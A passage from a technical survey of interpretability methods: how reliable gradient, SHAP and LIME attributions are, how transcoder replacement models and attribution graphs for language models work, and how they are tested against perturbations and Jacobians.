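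Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient can always distinguish a model that is sensitive to that feature from one that is nearly insensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients can't do this reliably, however small the change, because their values depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary models, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They checked whether each attribution predicted the direction of the effect and whether it identified the features with unusually large effects.

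SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a gradient to remain valid over the distances tested.

Their alternative is to change the feature, rerun the model and look at the result. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and an auditor wants to detect an effect of 0.01 from changes of up to 0.05. Five random trials would, by their formula, find such an effect at least 92 per cent of the time if only one feature varied. If ten features varied together, the same reliability would take roughly 20,000 trials, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing therefore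 takes far fewer trials for an applicant who asks only about her credit history than for an auditor who wants to know about every combination of pixels in a watermark.

### Scoring explanations by actual changes

Several familiar methods minimize infidelity, Yeh and colleagues' measure of average squared intervention error, for particular changes to the input. Setting one feature at a time to zero makes occlusion the best explanation, and removing random groups of features with the right weights makes SHAP the best.

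An explanation's score therefore depends heavily on how the test changes the input. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers blanked out square patches and found an infidelity of 5.78 for SHAP, about 16 for both integrated gradients and gradient × input, and 2.27 for an explanation fitted to square patches. When they instead made the changes that SHAP itself uses, SHAP scored best. Smoothing usually helped. On handwritten digits, with changes towards a noisy baseline, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image cut its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

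A method that minimises a measure will score best on that measure, so Yeh and colleagues also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied on the image and another on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half each model was using.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
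|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation fitted to the removal of either half | 0.00 | 88% |

The first three did no better than chance, and with so few people, the differences among them mean little. The fourth had an advantage because its changes corresponded exactly to the question, which is a good argument for choosing the intervention before choosing the explanation.

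Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an example in lending law. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a form of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and averages each factor's effect over mixtures of the two. But one purpose of the notices is to help people improve their applications, and for that an applicant needs to know the effect of changing one factor while keeping the rest of her profile the same. As the example of x₁x₂ shows, this effect can differ from the SHAP average by a factor of two.

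### Models that behave differently on synthetic inputs

LIME and SHAP test a model on synthetic inputs that may not resemble any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They started with a classifier that decided purely by race or gender and trained a second program to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. The combined model used the biased rule for records that looked real and a harmless rule for the rest.

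They tried this on records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime statistics for American communities, and German loan applications. The harmless rule used one feature unrelated to race or gender.

| Data | LIME ranked the harmless feature first | SHAP no longer ranked race or gender first | Model built to fool SHAP made the biased decision on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
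| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME made the biased decision on every real record in the test sets. In one COMPAS case, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its weight for the harmless feature went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool without changing decisions, and the models built to fool it departed from the biased rule on up to a quarter of real records.

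In these cases, LIME's surrogate closely described how the model treated the synthetic records. The mistake was to apply the conclusion to real people. The plain gradient uses no synthetic records, but a developer can also alter a model to change its gradients. A more promising check is to take a real record, change only the race, and run the model again. The altered record may still look real enough to trigger the biased rule, although Slack and colleagues did not test this.

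### Do smooth and robust models escape?

All these negative results depend on models that can change quickly, either near x or between x and the baseline. One could reply that explanations are reliable for models that can't change this quickly. Günther and colleagues' own theorems support this for gradients. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) adds that if a model is smooth enough, any attribution that is complete, linear and sensitive to the right features is close to gradient × input.

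For one feature at a distance D from its baseline, completeness makes the attribution divided by D equal to the average slope over that distance. If the curvature is at most B, this average differs from the slope at x by at most B·D/2. In the example 3x − 2x², B is 4 and D is 1, so the bound is 2. The difference reaches that bound, since the average slope is 1 and the slope at x is −1. The sign of the attribution is certain to be right only if the slope at x is steeper than B·D/2, which is demanding when the baseline is far away. Limiting only the slope does not help, because, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out, their theorem still holds for models with limited slopes.

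Robust image classifiers may come closer to meeting the condition. Yeh and colleagues found that training a network on worst-case changes to its inputs lowered the infidelity of its gradient. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) explains why the gradients of robust models often look meaningful to people. If a model responds less to changes that leave the surface of natural images than to changes along it, its gradient lies approximately along the surface. The off-surface part of the gradient, which is essentially random and which Anders and colleagues exploited, is then small. Srinivas and Bordt also identify a regime of excessive robustness, so making a model more robust does not always help.

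Smoothing the explanation is easier than retraining the model, but it solves a different problem. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the input moves a short distance, a SmoothGrad or C-LIME explanation changes by at most that distance times G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the noise level. More noise therefore makes the explanation more stable, whatever the model does. But stability is not evidence of accuracy. Yeh and colleagues note that the most stable explanation is a constant that ignores the model. With σ = 1, the explanation of x³ only changes from 3 to 3.03 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, but at x = 0 it overstates the effect of a step of 0.1 by a factor of 300.

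Developers can avoid this mismatch by deploying the smoothed model itself, so that the decision and the explanation come from the same function. The smoothed model is usually somewhat less accurate. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, found that mild smoothing gave a better balance between accuracy and stability than the heavy smoothing that earlier guarantees relied on.

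## Replacement models trained on outputs and tested by perturbation

A local explanation relates a network's output to its input but leaves out the steps in between. Researchers can trace those steps in the network itself, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the network's large components are mostly hard to understand directly. Researchers can instead trace the steps in a replacement model, whose parts are easier to interpret.

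Most of this work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, for each token, and every layer adds its results to that vector. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, and the other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), uses thousands of neurons to transform each token's vector separately. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders.

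### Training a transcoder

A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer, whose units are called features. From the MLP's input x, it computes

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec a + b_dec

Each row of W_enc determines when one feature is active, and the matching column of W_dec is the vector that the feature adds to the output. The standard loss, used for example in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), is

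|MLP(x) − T(x)|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term in the training loss measures how closely the replacement model matches the output of a single layer. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero so that a person has only a few features to interpret for each token. Neither term depends on how the output responds to a perturbation.

The penalty reduces accuracy somewhat, even when a feature could reproduce the MLP's output exactly. If a feature with a decoder vector of length 1 needs an activation of 3 to reproduce the output, the loss is (3 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 3 − λ/2. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) keeps every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors.

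Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. A feature in an ordinary, per-layer transcoder contributes only to the output of its own layer's MLP, while a cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer n is therefore

ŷ_n = W_(1→n) a_1 + W_(2→n) a_2 + … + W_(n→n) a_n

where a_m lists the activations of the features that read at layer m. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over all layers, plus

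λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖W_i‖ · a_i)

‖W_i‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end. The tanh function levels off at 1, so for strong activations the penalty roughly counts the active features. They used JumpReLU units instead of ReLU units. A JumpReLU unit passes a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero.

Cross-layer features make explanations shorter. When a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the surrogate has a different causal structure from the original model, which would be the case if the original really builds up the concept over several layers.

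Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and an error of 21.7 per cent.

### From transcoders to a replacement model

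Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a replacement model that can run on any text. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Each part was trained on the original's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier parts have distorted. Small errors therefore push later layers off-distribution and compound.

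The test was hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on different prompts without this restriction.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its activations, then make three changes to the replacement:

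1. They add an error term to each reconstructed MLP output, equal to the difference between the original's output and the reconstruction.
2. They fix the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on every other token, at its recorded values.
3. They fix the denominators that the model uses to normalise the residual stream.

Every activation and output now equals the original's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

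For a single layer, an error term is only a constant offset, so it does not reduce the intervention error. In a deep network, error terms help because each later transcoder then starts from the original model's activations, so its slopes are evaluated at the right point. But these are still the transcoder's slopes, and it was not trained to match them to the MLP's.

### Reading an attribution graph

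An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the scores of likely next tokens. The strength of an edge from one feature to another is

activation of the source × derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation

This derivative covers only direct routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention pattern, not routes through other features. The direct routes are linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, apart from constant terms.

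Suppose feature A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to feature B, so the edge from A to B is 1. If a token embedding contributes 0.7 to B and an error term contributes 0.3, B's total input is 2 and A supplies half of it. To measure indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues convert the edges into shares, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along each path. If B supplies 60 per cent of the input to the output score and A supplies 10 per cent directly, A's influence on the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4.

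Switching off A should lower B's total input from 2 to 1. But if B's threshold is 1.5, B will switch off completely, and its activation will fall by 2. An edge is a slope, so it can mispredict even the local replacement model's response to a large change.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. They also group similar features by hand. In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of paths estimates the size of the sum, while another uses a feature for "6 plus 9" to compute the last digit, 5.

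They checked this account by reversing the sign of features in the original model. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91. The graph correctly separated the two groups of paths but did not predict the exact result.

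### Perturbing the original and the replacement

Ameisen and colleagues also ran three more systematic tests on the 18-layer model.

| Test | Change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the output | Switch off each feature in turn, on 20 prompts | Influence in the graph and the change in the original's output distribution | Influence was a better predictor than direct edges or activation strength |
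| Influence on other features | Switch off each feature in turn, on 20 prompts | Influence in the graph and the change in later features' activations | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| Response of the whole model | Perturb one token's activations | Resulting changes in the original and the local replacement model | One layer later, cosine similarity of about 0.8 and normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

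The correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that a graph can identify features worth testing, but it does not show that the graph predicts their effects. Ameisen and colleagues compared absolute values because influence has no sign, so a predicted increase that turned out to be a decrease could still count as a success. They also held attention fixed during the interventions, which they note nearly forces direct effects between features to agree with the graph. They say the informative results are the knock-on effects further along a path.

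The third test comes closest to measuring intervention error, because it subtracts each model's unperturbed activations and compares the resulting changes. The perturbation was a change to an earlier feature, a step in the direction that most activates a feature, or a step in a random direction. If both models' changes had the same length, a cosine similarity of 0.8 would imply a normalized squared error of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4, compared with 1 for a surrogate that predicted no change. The results one layer later are therefore consistent with a surrogate that predicts a change of about the right size but 37 degrees away from the true direction.

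The discrepancies grew over later layers. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, but its size could become very inaccurate. The local replacement model's outputs on the prompt had matched exactly before the perturbation, so that match could not reveal these errors.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed denominators explain much of the error in size. Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Adding a perturbation of length 10 at right angles to a vector of length 10 raises the total length to 14.1, so the original model passes on the perturbation at 71 per cent of its strength. The local replacement model still divides by the old length, so it passes the perturbation on at full strength.

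Transcoders with more features (larger dictionaries) reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but their responses to perturbation were slightly less faithful in direction and had worse errors in size. As with the sine ripple, the error in the outputs can shrink without the error in the slope shrinking.

The comparison between the two kinds of transcoder also depends on the criterion.

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
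|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original's most likely token | Higher | Lower |
| Average path length in the graph, one example prompt | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score, another example prompt | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score, same prompt | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Direction of response to perturbations | Similar | Similar |
| Squared error one layer after a perturbation | Higher | Lower |
| Growth of squared error over several layers, largest dictionaries | Slightly slower | Slightly faster |

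The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are only partly explained. Cross-layer transcoders look clearly better on outputs and on these graph scores, but not on responses to perturbations. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the transcoders' errors may grow more slowly because cross-layer features create shorter paths, which leave fewer places for errors to accumulate.

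Interventions in the paper's case studies usually had the expected effect, which seems at odds with the decline over several layers, but the case studies were a less demanding test. The researchers perturbed whole groups of features, checked mainly the direction of the effect, and usually chose the layer where the effect was largest. Setting a feature to zero often changed too little, so they had to multiply it by −1 or an even more negative number. They conclude that their accounts may be accurate at a very coarse level.

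None of these tests covers effects that work by changing where the model attends. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)". The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

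A real language model's true circuit is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a replacement model has found it. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, got around this by building a tiny network by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR means that exactly one of the pair is 1. The first layer has four neurons:

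e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The other pair works in the same way. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It gives 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise, so the answer depends on intermediate results from the first layer.

Both kinds of transcoder learned to reconstruct the outputs perfectly when trained on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read the intermediate results, as the real neuron does. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features at all. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the statement true, and they wrote the final answer directly.

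The two models respond differently to an intervention. Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that e, g and i are all 1. If we erase e before the second layer reads it, the original's final answer falls to 0. The replacement model computes the answer directly from the first-layer features, so its answer stays at 1 unless the erasure happens to activate a dormant second-layer feature. The intervention error is as large as the original answer, even though the output error is zero on every input.

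The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. A faithful account needs an active feature in each layer, while the shortcut gives features that are already active in the first layer an extra decoder vector. If the penalty depends only on the number of active features, the extra vector adds nothing to it. Under the penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues, the extra vector adds something, but less than a separate feature would. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for two separate features. Over ten layers, the comparison is 3.16 to 10, and the tanh function reduces the shortcut's penalty further. Adding up the lengths separately for each layer would remove the advantage that comes from combining them.

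Lookup tables become impractical as problems grow. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, a lookup table would have to cover the 1,024 combinations that make the statement true, whereas the two-step circuit would need only 21 neurons. A transcoder trained on a real model may therefore have to keep more of the intermediate steps than one trained on the toy network.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

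Lange and colleagues describe their evidence from real language models as preliminary. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in nearly the same way had similar numbers in every layer. One would expect this difference if the cross-layer transcoder's early features were taking over work from later layers.

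They also compared existing cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the direct contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs they were spread fairly evenly over all layers. But different teams had trained the two sets of transcoders, so differences in training may account for part of the result.

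The per-layer and cross-layer graphs for one prompt led to different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against these features made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer graph had no matching features, which suggested that the model had memorised the licence.

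The steering shows that the verb features can affect the answer, a possibility the cross-layer account leaves out. The steering does not prove that the model normally relies on these features, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be right.

A later result suggests that activity need not concentrate in the first layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives each token a fixed number of active features, and training determines how they are divided among the layers. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger open model, the transcoder concentrated its features in the intermediate layers, which were the hardest to reconstruct. It also had lower reconstruction error and better replacement and completeness scores than earlier methods. But those two scores describe the surrogate's own graph, and a shortcut like the one in the toy network could score well on them.

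Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its weights resembled those of any neuron in the original model, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not follow the original model's computation.

Their comparison of per-layer transcoders with the MLP's own neurons shows that even two forms of output matching can rank surrogates differently. They kept only the most active neurons for each token, set the rest to zero, and trained a linear correction to the result. On Gemma 3 4B, this reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what a transcoder learns to lower its reconstruction error therefore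 seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

The features also depend heavily on the transcoder's random starting weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same kind of transcoder twice with different starting weights, only about 22,000 of the million features in one run had a close match in the other. A conclusion based on a single feature may not hold after retraining, even if both transcoders reconstruct the MLP equally well.

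### Replacing only what changed

A surrogate that covers less of the original has less to get wrong. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied how further training turns a language model into a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. They replaced each MLP in the reasoning model with the earlier model's MLP plus a small transcoder, called an adapter, that only had to supply the difference.

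The training loss compares the two models' final output distributions and internal activations, and includes a sparsity penalty. It also has a "bridging" term, in which one model runs up to a certain layer and passes its activations to the remaining layers of the other, and the final predictions should still match the reasoning model's. This is done at every layer and in both directions, so each adapter has to work with the reasoning model's layers as well as with other adapters.

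The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differed from that of the reasoning model, which had 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Earlier model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the earlier model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| With adapters, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| With ordinary MLPs retrained on the same data | 8.5% |

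The last row shows roughly the best result to expect from the training data, so the densest adapters lost little by being sparse. Typical transcoders for whole MLPs use 20 to 200 active features.

To test internal faithfulness, Hu and colleagues replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. The output was always closer to the reasoning model's than when they replaced every layer, and it got closer as they replaced fewer layers. This suggests that later adapters were not compensating for mistakes in earlier ones. An output test alone could not have ruled out such compensation. However, this is only a mild test of interventions, because the only disturbance each layer receives is the small error from the layers before it.

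An attribution graph for the word "Wait", which the reasoning model often uses to interrupt itself, pointed to two groups of features, one that promotes words of hesitation and another that is active on the fixed formatting tokens of the prompt. Together the groups contained 5,623 features, about 2.5 per cent of the total. To test the graph's conclusion, the researchers removed these features from the adapters. This reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Accuracy fell on only one of four benchmarks, from 26 to 20 per cent.

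The reasoning model itself has no such features to remove, so Hu and colleagues subtracted the features' output from it. Subtracting at full strength made the text incoherent. At half strength, the answers became shorter, as predicted, but accuracy fell more than it had in the surrogate. The finding that these features lengthen answers therefore held in the reasoning model, but the finding that removing them barely reduces accuracy held less well. Some of that difference may be due to the cruder intervention.

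### Testing a graph's suggestions in an image generator

Mazur and colleagues applied the same approach to FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns noise into an image in four steps. They trained per-layer transcoders and drew attribution graphs for individual features. They then changed the features the graphs pointed to and examined the finished images. During these tests, transcoders replaced only the MLPs that contained those features. The rest of the generator ran unchanged, including dozens of layers the graphs did not cover.

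For ten of the experiments, annotators compared images with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which. In one set, the researchers tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour when the prompt asked for another. With the same limit on changes, intervening on features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they tended to be active at the same time as the target.

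The researchers examined about 2,000 features and drew about 150 graphs, so they could have reported only the successes. They say they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, before they knew whether the intervention would work. The comparison with co-active features shows what the edges add. Both methods select features that are active on the prompt, but only the graph uses the surrogate's derivatives to estimate which of them affect the target.

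## Replacement models judged by their Jacobians

The edges of an attribution graph are derivatives, but ordinary transcoder training rewards only matching outputs. In August 2025, Olah published a note with a toy model in which a transcoder reproduces a layer's outputs through the wrong mechanism. He then tested whether adding a derivative term to the loss would correct the mechanism.

### A feature the original does not have

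The original in the toy model returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU units per input can do this exactly:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A sparse transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data a single point, p, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and a 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that is active on p and writes p straight to the output. The original treats p like any other data point, so this feature describes a mechanism the original lacks.

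The sparsity penalty favors the false feature because the real mechanism needs three active features at p, while the false mechanism needs only one. Whether false features formed depended on repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

With only three inputs, we can write out both Jacobians. At p = (1, 1, 1), suppose the transcoder's only active feature is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

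and that it adds its activation to all three outputs. The activation at p is 1, so the transcoder's output is (1, 1, 1), the same as the original's. The slopes are very different.

| Output | Original's slopes for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Transcoder's slopes for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The original's Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on the corresponding input, whereas every transcoder output depends on every input. If x₁ falls by 0.1, the original's output becomes (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder's becomes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The output error at p is zero, but the Jacobian alignment is only 0.58.

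Olah added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss. In the example, this penalty equals 6, because six entries are wrong by 1. He estimated the penalty with the random-vector shortcut described earlier. If the vector's entries are 1 or −1 at random, the estimate is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages to 6. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the shortcut compares 2,560 numbers per token instead of about 6.6 million.

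With the penalty, the false feature disappeared, although the features for the first three inputs still pointed slightly in the wrong directions. The penalty does not rule out all memorisation. If the original had memorised p, its Jacobian at p would have been mixed, and the penalty would have favoured a transcoder with a matching feature.

### From Jacobians to mechanisms

Comparing weights directly would not work as well, because layers with different weights can carry out the same computation and have the same Jacobian. For a ReLU layer,

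J(x) = sum over active neurons of w_out w_inᵀ

where w_in lists the weights into a neuron and w_out the weights out of it. Each term is a matrix whose entries are an output weight times an input weight.

The Jacobian at a single input doesn't determine each neuron's contribution, because many different sets of matrices add up to the same total. But when the input crosses a boundary where one neuron switches off, the Jacobian changes by exactly that neuron's term. The Jacobians at many inputs therefore contain nearly everything about what each neuron reads, what it writes and which other neurons are active with it. This is why Olah regards the Jacobian as a natural description of a single layer's mechanism.

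He also argues that an ordinary transcoder has limited room to go wrong, because it has to reproduce the real residual stream after one step of computation. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, and the one that Lange and colleagues trained on their XOR network skipped the second layer and still gave perfect outputs. A Jacobian comparison at that layer would have exposed the shortcut, because the original's second-layer neuron, when active, has a slope of 1 for each of its inputs, while a replacement layer with no features has a slope of 0.

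### How the penalty could go wrong

A transcoder might satisfy the Jacobian-matching penalty without learning the right mechanism. Olah points out that a feature with large weights and a very negative bias can have a steep slope while it is barely active. For example, ReLU(10x₁ − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at x₁ = 1, but a slope of 10. A transcoder could keep its false feature and add a few such features to correct the slopes, with little effect on its outputs or on a penalty that sums activations. The tanh penalty discourages this because it comes closer to counting active features. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

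Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. Researchers believe that language models use superposition, representing more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several shared neurons. Suppose a feature uses ten neurons, all of which also serve other features. When the feature is active, the layer responds strongly in the feature's own direction and weakly in nine others, as a side effect of the sharing. A transcoder that copied all ten directions would reproduce the side effects as well as the computation. Olah therefore expects the best transcoder to match the Jacobian only partly, but how closely it should match remains an open question.

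Olah calls the note very preliminary and compares it to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The evidence for the penalty comes from one small problem with a known answer. He mentions that colleagues were working on how the ideas might relate to real models.

### Few active features, few directions

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the Jacobians of transcoders for a real language model, the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues also used. They introduced Jacobian alignment and found that it tended to fall as transcoders grew larger. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar decline in how well the direction of the response to perturbations matched the original model's.

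Sparsity makes a transcoder readable, but it also limits how closely the transcoder's Jacobian can match that of the MLP it replaces. The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each active feature. With 50 active features, the transcoder can therefore respond to changes in at most 50 independent input directions, while the MLP may respond to changes in thousands.

Lindsey and colleagues propose a replacement layer called a MOLT, in which each unit applies a small matrix to the layer's input instead of writing a fixed vector:

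f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) · U_t V_t x

Here φ decides whether unit t is active, and U_t V_t is its matrix. In the best version of the MOLT, each unit's matrix covered between 32 and 512 directions. MOLTs, like transcoders, are trained to match outputs, with a sparsity penalty. Their Jacobian alignment was substantially higher than that of transcoders with the same number of active units, and it was more stable as the MOLTs grew. A better architecture can thus improve how well derivatives match, even when the loss has no derivative term.

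MOLTs also matched outputs better. In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately than transcoders that had used 1,024 times as much computation. But MOLTs are harder to interpret. A transcoder feature always adds the same vector, while the effect of a MOLT unit depends on the input, and Lindsey and colleagues could not always tell what the units did.

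### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to find which features account for a transcoder's Jacobian. Many features were near-copies of single neurons in the original MLP, with input and output weights that both closely matched the same neuron's. In one transcoder, two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these "neuron features" made up 8.9 per cent of the features but 63.8 per cent of the activations.

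At that layer, the whole transcoder had a Jacobian alignment of about 0.3 with the MLP. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. The neuron features' result is unsurprising, because they copy the neuron weights that make up the MLP's Jacobian. The low figure for the other features is more informative, because a feature that combined several neurons in a way the MLP uses should have contributed to the alignment.

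An alignment of 0.3 means that the transcoder's Jacobian, even when rescaled to fit as well as possible, accounts for only 9 per cent (0.3²) of the squared size of the MLP's. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how much of this shortfall is due to sparsity by keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, as many as the transcoder had active features. In the late layers of three Gemma models, the pruned MLP's alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders', and most of the way to the best score possible for any matrix limited to that many directions. Sparsity therefore explains much of the shortfall, but the transcoders also scored lower than sparsity requires.

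The training history suggests why. In one set of transcoders, the neuron features had turned completely away from their random starting directions, while the other features' input weights still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. Two unrelated random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so a good part of these weights is left over from before training. If real activations hardly vary along the leftover directions, the output loss has no reason to remove them, but they still enter the Jacobian. The bank classifier with its redundant tax feature had arbitrary slopes for the same reason. (In a second set, trained with JumpReLU units, most of the features that were ever active had moved a long way.)

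Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a transcoder reached the same loss faster when each feature's input weights started near those of a neuron. After training, 92 per cent of its features had input weights resembling a neuron's, compared with 11 per cent after a random start. Two transcoders can therefore reconstruct a layer equally well but suggest very different things about what its features respond to.

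The features that do not copy neurons may still be useful for detecting what information is present, even if they do not describe how the MLP computes its output. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers picked the transcoder feature that best detected the pair. In 75.6 per cent of cases, the text that activated the feature most strongly contained the pair, compared with zero per cent for single neurons.

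### Removing the features for addition

All these alignments are first-order comparisons. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they did not extend their analysis of faithfulness to interventions in general, though they ran one ablation on arithmetic. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a transcoder for that layer and found 87 features that wrote to the same small part of the output. Of these, 63 had output weights close to those of one of the 28 neurons. They then subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output in the original model.

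| Removed from the original | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features closest to neurons | 75.2% |
| The same 63, with their contributions reversed instead of removed | 43.7% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

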